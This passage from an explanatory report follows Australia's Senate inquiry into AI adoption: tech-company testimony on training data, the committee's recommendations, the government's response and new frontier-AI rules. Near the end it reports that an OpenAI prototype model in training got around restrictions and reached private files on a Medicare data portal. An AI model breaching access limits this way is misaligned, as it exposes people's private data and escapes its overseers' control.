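| Sheldon | Workplace participation | 29 August |
| Pocock | Regulating deepfakes | 29 August |
| Pocock | Funding and structure of an AI safety institute | 29 August |
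| Shoebridge | Engaging government on AI safety policy that cuts across departments | 29 August |
| Shoebridge | How the Canadian and European AI acts would apply in Australia | 30 August |

Pocock asked about the institute's funding and structure, treating it as something Australia might build, and he later cited Sadler's evidence in his additional comments to the final report. Sheldon's only question on notice to the safety advocates was about work. This is unsurprising given his record in the union movement, and it suggests that he was looking for a connection between their concerns and his own.

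An institute and new laws both depended on the government, whose officials also testified that day. The industry department told senators that voluntary AI standards were imminent, and it published them in September along with proposals for mandatory guardrails. Shoebridge asked the department to commit to a time frame, and it replied in writing on 24 September.

Pocock asked the Attorney-General's Department about banning or criminalising deepfakes in elections, and Shoebridge asked it about the drafting of laws to follow a review of the *Privacy Act*. The government had responded to that review in September 2023, but at the time of the hearing almost a year later, companies were still training models on personal data under the old law.

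### Meta and the posts since 2007

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, testified on 11 September. She confirmed Shoebridge's claim that Meta had used people's public posts since 2007 unless they had deliberately made them private. Meta had acknowledged in 2023 that it trained AI on public text and photographs from Facebook and Instagram, according to Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*. The hearing made clear that the oldest of this material dated from 2007. Meta's generative models came much later, although some press reports gave the impression that it had been training AI on the posts since 2007.

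Claybaugh said that Meta did not take data from the accounts of people under 18, but she accepted that it could have trained on photographs of children that adults had posted (Muscat, 2024, *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data*). Excluding children's accounts therefore gives little protection to a child whose parents share family pictures publicly.

Meta let users in Europe, but not Australia, opt out of having their posts used for AI training. Claybaugh attributed the difference to an ongoing legal question in Europe about how privacy law applies to such training. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they’ve been stealing Aussie content to ‘train AI tools’* (2024) reports that Meta's representatives also told the committee that it was "incredibly helpful to have a lot of data from Australians", and that the company would not extend the European option to them. Claybaugh's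 explanation supports the view that companies offer this choice where the law puts pressure on them.

Australians could set their posts to private, but they would lose their public audience, which a small business or an artist may need. Changing the setting also would not remove what an existing model had already learned. When a senator asked whether someone using Facebook in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to train a technology that did not exist, Claybaugh replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

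### Sheldon's written questions

Sheldon sent written questions to Google and Amazon on 9 September and to Meta on 27 September. Google and Amazon had returned their first answers from the August hearing on 6 September, and Meta on 18 September, so he was probably following up on answers that had not satisfied him. Google took 11 days to respond to these questions, Meta 27 and Amazon 30.

All three companies told him that they trained on publicly available information and that website owners could block them with robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages not to collect. This helps a newspaper that runs its own site, but does little for a novelist whose book someone else has pirated, or for a Facebook user, who can't control Facebook's robots.txt file.

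Sheldon also asked Google which of 28 named products had supplied user data for training. Google again said it trained only on publicly available data and referred him to its privacy policy. He sent Amazon a list of questions about Alexa recordings. The company left most of them unanswered and pointed to its privacy policy and terms of use. On Kindle, Audible and Prime Video, Amazon wrote that "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data", weeks after Levey had said in August that he did not know.

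Together with the testimony, the written answers give this picture:

| Subject | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work without permission | Admitted it | Declined to disclose its sources | Said it could not know which public data was protected |
| Content on the company's own platforms | Declined to answer about YouTube | Declined to answer about Kindle and Audible | Admitted using public Facebook and Instagram posts |
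| More private data | Ruled out Cloud and Workspace by default, gave a general answer on other products | Admitted using some Alexa recordings | Did not answer about Messenger and WhatsApp |

Amazon said that it is a rights holder itself and takes concerns about intellectual property seriously, but this does not explain why it keeps its sources secret. Meta's reason was the scale of its data, which it said made it "infeasible" to document individual items or to know whether each was under copyright. That is plausible for billions of web pages, but much less convincing for a known collection of more than 200,000 pirated books, including up to 18,000 Australian works, over which authors were suing Meta in the United States. A company can tell whether it has downloaded a collection without checking the copyright of every item. The lawsuits also gave Meta a motive to say as little as possible,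 though it did not give them as its reason.

The committee's charge that the companies evaded its questions is strongest against Amazon, which would not disclose whether it had trained on books and recordings in its own catalogue. The charge is also fair against Meta on private messages, since the company could have answered yes or no. But it does not fit all the evidence, because Longcroft's admission on copyright and Doshi's answer on Workspace were both direct.

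The Parliament of Australia's final report faults Meta for not answering Sheldon in writing about photographs of children on adults' accounts, but Claybaugh had already told the hearing that Meta could have used them. Meta did leave open whether it used photographs posted by children who had since turned 18.

The companies were hardly more open with researchers. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI models on 100 measures of disclosure, gave Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41 in May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49. The developers it assessed disclosed least about their data, including whether it contained copyrighted or personal material.

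## The reports, Sheldon's verdict and the government's answer

On 17 September 2024, two days before the committee was due to report, the Senate extended its deadline to 26 November. This gave the senators three weeks after the American election of 5 November to study how generative AI had affected it. The committee had already advised on Australian elections in an interim report in October.

### Deepfakes and elections

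In its final report, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence dates the interim report to 10 October 2023. The year should be 2024, since the Senate did not create the committee until March 2024.

The majority made five recommendations in the interim report. It wanted voluntary codes on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content in place before the federal election due by May 2025. It asked the government to review stronger measures, including binding codes for developers and platforms and a ban on political deepfakes during election periods, but only in time for the election after that. It wanted any such laws to fit with the government's plans on high-risk AI, misinformation and political advertising. It also wanted the planned duties for high-risk AI to cover systems used in politics, and called for better education about AI for the public, politicians and officials.

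On this timetable, Australia would rely on voluntary compliance in 2025. A watermarking code does little to stop someone from damaging a candidate with a fake video, because they can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

After the US election, the committee concluded that AI did not appear to have significantly affected the campaign or the result, and that there were relatively few reports of deepfakes. It did find significant disinformation, some of it from Russia. But the best-known incidents, such as fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, did not involve AI-generated content.

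Those incidents weaken the case for an election law aimed only at AI, since a ban on deepfakes would not have stopped any of them. The committee still endorsed its five recommendations again. It also wanted social media platforms to be accountable for what they publish, which would help whether or not AI was used to make the material.

According to the Australian Government, a federal taskforce on electoral integrity judged that AI had not interfered with the running of Australia's 2025 election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. In 2024 the government introduced a bill to make campaigners label digitally altered material, but by March 2026 it was waiting for another parliamentary inquiry before considering changes to electoral law.

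### Everyday harm and catastrophe

The committee delivered its final report on 26 November 2024. Most of it concerned harms people could already see, such as biased decisions, false answers from chatbots, lost creative income and surveillance at work. The committee thought organisations could multiply the effects of a biased system by using it to make many decisions. It also suggested that generative AI might be unsuitable for some high-risk settings, because nobody can fully establish how such a model produces a particular output.

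The committee devoted about a page of its chapter on regulation to frontier models and catastrophic risk. It concluded that preventing catastrophic uses of AI was "a key consideration" for regulation. But it did not mention catastrophic risk in any of its 13 recommendations, or recommend the AI safety institute that Good Ancestors Policy had proposed.

| Recommendations | Subject | What the committee wanted |
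|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Regulation | A dedicated law for high-risk AI, with a flexible definition that includes general-purpose models |
| 4 | Australian industry | More support for AI that Australia can develop itself, drawing on its existing strengths and First Nations perspectives |
| 5–7 | Work | High-risk status for AI that affects workers' rights, use of safety law, and consultation |
| 8–10 | Creative work | Disclosure of copyrighted training data, licences and payment |
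| 11–12 | Automated decisions | A right to meaningful information about decisions, and a legal framework and monitoring body for government systems |
| 13 | Infrastructure | Coordinated planning so that the growth of AI infrastructure is sustainable and in the national interest |

### A dedicated law

The first three recommendations built on *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, a paper the industry department published in September 2024. The paper proposed ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. These organisations would have to test their systems before and during use, tell users and others in the supply chain how the systems worked, and make someone accountable for managing the risks.

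These duties were meant to prevent harm, whereas a discrimination claim or a lawsuit usually comes after the harm is done. The department argued that prevention suited AI because its harms could spread quickly, affect whole groups and vary greatly with the setting. It also mentioned catastrophic harm, for example through weapons.

The government offered three ways of making the guardrails law. Under Option 1, it would write them into existing laws sector by sector, so a medical tool and a lending model might come under different regulators. Option 2 was a framework law that would take effect through changes to existing laws. Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy. In an earlier government consultation, industry groups had generally preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones.

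The committee chose Option 3, a single act. This would cover uses that fall between regulators, and a company selling the same system to hospitals, banks and employers would have one set of core duties. The main disadvantage is duplication, since a bank's AI would also have to comply with financial law.

Recommendation 2 dealt with the definition of "high risk", which the government had left open in January. The committee wanted general principles supported by a non-exhaustive list of examples. Companies could check the list for the obvious cases, and regulators could apply the principles to uses that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. A closed list would give companies more certainty but would soon be out of date.

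Recommendation 3 was to include general-purpose models, including large language models, on that list. They fit awkwardly on a list of uses, because the same model can help one person write a recipe and another plan a fraud, and its developer cannot assess every use in advance. But if the law covered only the uses, the duties would fall mainly on a school or small business that had bought the model and could not test it properly. Listing the model itself would place some of the burden on the developer.

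Recommendation 3 is too broad. The committee had defined frontier models as a particularly dangerous kind of general-purpose system, but it recommended high-risk status for all general-purpose systems. A small language model with modest abilities could therefore face the same duties as the most capable one. The European Union's AI Act partly avoids this problem by reserving extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a classification based partly on the amount of computing used to train them.

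### Workers and creators

Under recommendation 5, any definition of high-risk AI would clearly include uses that affect people's rights at work. Recommendation 6 would apply work health and safety law to AI, an approach that unions and two technology companies had supported at the hearings. The committee was more cautious in recommendation 7, asking the government to consult workers and employers on whether further regulation was needed and what form it should take. The committee did not go as far as the unions, which had demanded that employers consult their staff before introducing any AI system.

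The committee adopted much of what artists and writers had asked for. Under Recommendation 9, developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, license them and pay for them. In Recommendation 10, the committee asked for urgent consultation on paying creators when companies sell AI-generated output based on the creators' work. It did not choose a payment method, which was sensible because it is hard to trace an output to particular works.

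Its language was much less cautious. Recommendation 8 called for continued consultation on "the unprecedented theft" of creators' work by multinational technology companies. Google had admitted training on copyrighted work without permission, but it was unsettled whether that broke Australian law, and this could depend on where the copying took place. A Senate committee cannot decide that question, so "theft" is best understood as a moral judgement.

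### Sheldon's "pirates"

Sheldon used similar language when he released the report. He called the technology giants "pirates" rather than pioneers, said they were plundering Australian culture, data and creativity, and compared their evasions at the hearings to a "cheap magic trick". He also said that AI could greatly improve productivity and wellbeing, so he did not oppose the technology itself, but he was concerned about how its benefits and burdens would be shared.

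He had made a similar argument for truck drivers as a union leader, saying that powerful companies were saving money at the expense of people with little bargaining power. The argument suited the evidence on creative work, where the companies had a product to sell and the voice actors had lost contracts. It fits catastrophic risk less well, because if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the victims might have no economic relationship with its developer, and paying for training data would not make them safer.

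Sheldon wanted general-purpose models treated as "high-risk by default", with compulsory testing, transparency and accountability. Those rules could also reduce catastrophic risks, but he linked them mainly to what the companies took from Australia and what they gave back. He left most of the argument about weapons and loss of human control to the safety advocates and David Pocock.

### Objections from both sides

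James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, the committee's Coalition members, dissented. They saw AI as a greater threat to cyber security, national security and democratic institutions than to the creative industries, and they wanted protections that would not sacrifice jobs and productivity. They also objected to automatically classifying workplace AI as high-risk.

Their concern about over-regulation is partly justified. Software that affects workers' rights could include an ordinary rostering program, and a small café might struggle with duties designed for a large employer. But the recommendation did not cover all AI at work, since a spelling checker or a stock forecast would not normally affect anyone's rights. A clear exemption for minor uses would have answered much of the objection. The Australian Government later noted that the Coalition had commented on all 13 recommendations without offering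 any of its own.

In their additional comments, the Greens complained that the majority had not recommended an overall strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with places such as Britain, Europe and California. They made four recommendations, which the government later answered under the topics of data centres, work, copyright and automated decisions. Pocock also made four, which the government answered under AI safety, elections and copyright.

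The Coalition emphasised national security, which in some ways put it closer than Sheldon to the safety advocates' concerns about catastrophic risk. Sheldon and the Coalition differed over how much to regulate. Both might have supported a narrow law on the most dangerous models, but the committee had included those models in a much broader package.

### The government's response

The Senate expects the government to respond within three months, but the government took far longer, tabling its response on 1 April 2026. *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, also places the tabling in April.

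By then the government had changed direction. In December 2025 it had released a National AI Plan. The plan's chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, promised to update laws and introduce "targeted laws where needed" rather than a single AI Act. In its response to the committee, the government grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which it accepted or rejected. It said that established laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI.

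Answering by theme made it easy for the government to avoid replying directly to recommendations 1 to 3. It could describe many useful activities under "AI safety and regulation" without explaining why it no longer favoured the binding guardrails it had proposed in a paper 18 months earlier. It had said in that paper that the regulatory system was unfit for the distinct risks of AI, so the change needed an explanation.

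The government did establish an AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years. Ayres and Charlton had announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities and share information. According to the government's response, the institute would test frontier models and help ministers and regulators keep the law up to date, but it would "not be a regulator", so it could not itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

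The results for the other recommendations were mixed:

| Subject | The government's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work | Continued talks with unions and employers; a review of model safety laws was considering AI |
| Copyright | No exception for text and data mining; still considering licensing and cheaper enforcement |
| Automated decisions by government | Developing a legal framework, after accepting the relevant recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission |
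| Right to information about automated decisions | Under consideration |
| Data centres | Developing voluntary principles with the states and territories |

Creators gained the most from the decision to refuse a copyright exception for text and data mining. The exception would have let developers copy works for training without permission, as Google and others wanted. Creators kept their existing rights but did not get the disclosure they needed to find out who had used their work.

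The government was more definite about automated decisions than about AI generally, partly because of the Robodebt royal commission, which had examined an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the *Privacy Act* must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they substantially automate and the personal information they use. This requirement is weaker than recommendation 11, which would let people ask how an organisation had made a particular decision.

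On jobs, the government relied on an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, its workforce advisory body, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency did not expect the most significant effects on employment for at least a decade. But it had based this analysis on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Newer models could already do much more by the time of the government's response, so the estimate was a poor basis for reassurance. The government acknowledged that the effects were uncertain.

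### The Medicare portal and binding duties

In July 2026, the government moved away from relying on existing law. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Tim Ayres, by then the industry minister, had been one of the three senators behind the motion that created Sheldon's committee. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, which would include energy rules for data centres and compensation for Australian creators. The government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

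In September the government learned that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access in June to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the model was a prototype in training that got around restrictions to reach a section holding private files. OpenAI first told the government that September, by writing to a general email address that staff checked once a day.

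In the breach, OpenAI failed to keep a model under control during training, then took about three months to report what happened. A better privacy policy or copyright law would not have prevented either failure. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would have come too late, because this model was still in development.

A new joint parliamentary committee was already studying AI. On 12 October it wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese with early advice, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had apologised to the committee and said the company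 would support compulsory incident reporting.

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

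The regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

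These duties overlap with the 2024 committee's third recommendation, but there is no good evidence that the inquiry led to them. White and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) both describe them as the government's response to the OpenAI incident. The duties are also much narrower than the law Sheldon's committee wanted. For example, an employer using AI to select job applicants would face no new duty under the frontier rules unless it also developed frontier models.

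The regulator still needed legislation before it could enforce anything. The joint committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, later in November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.
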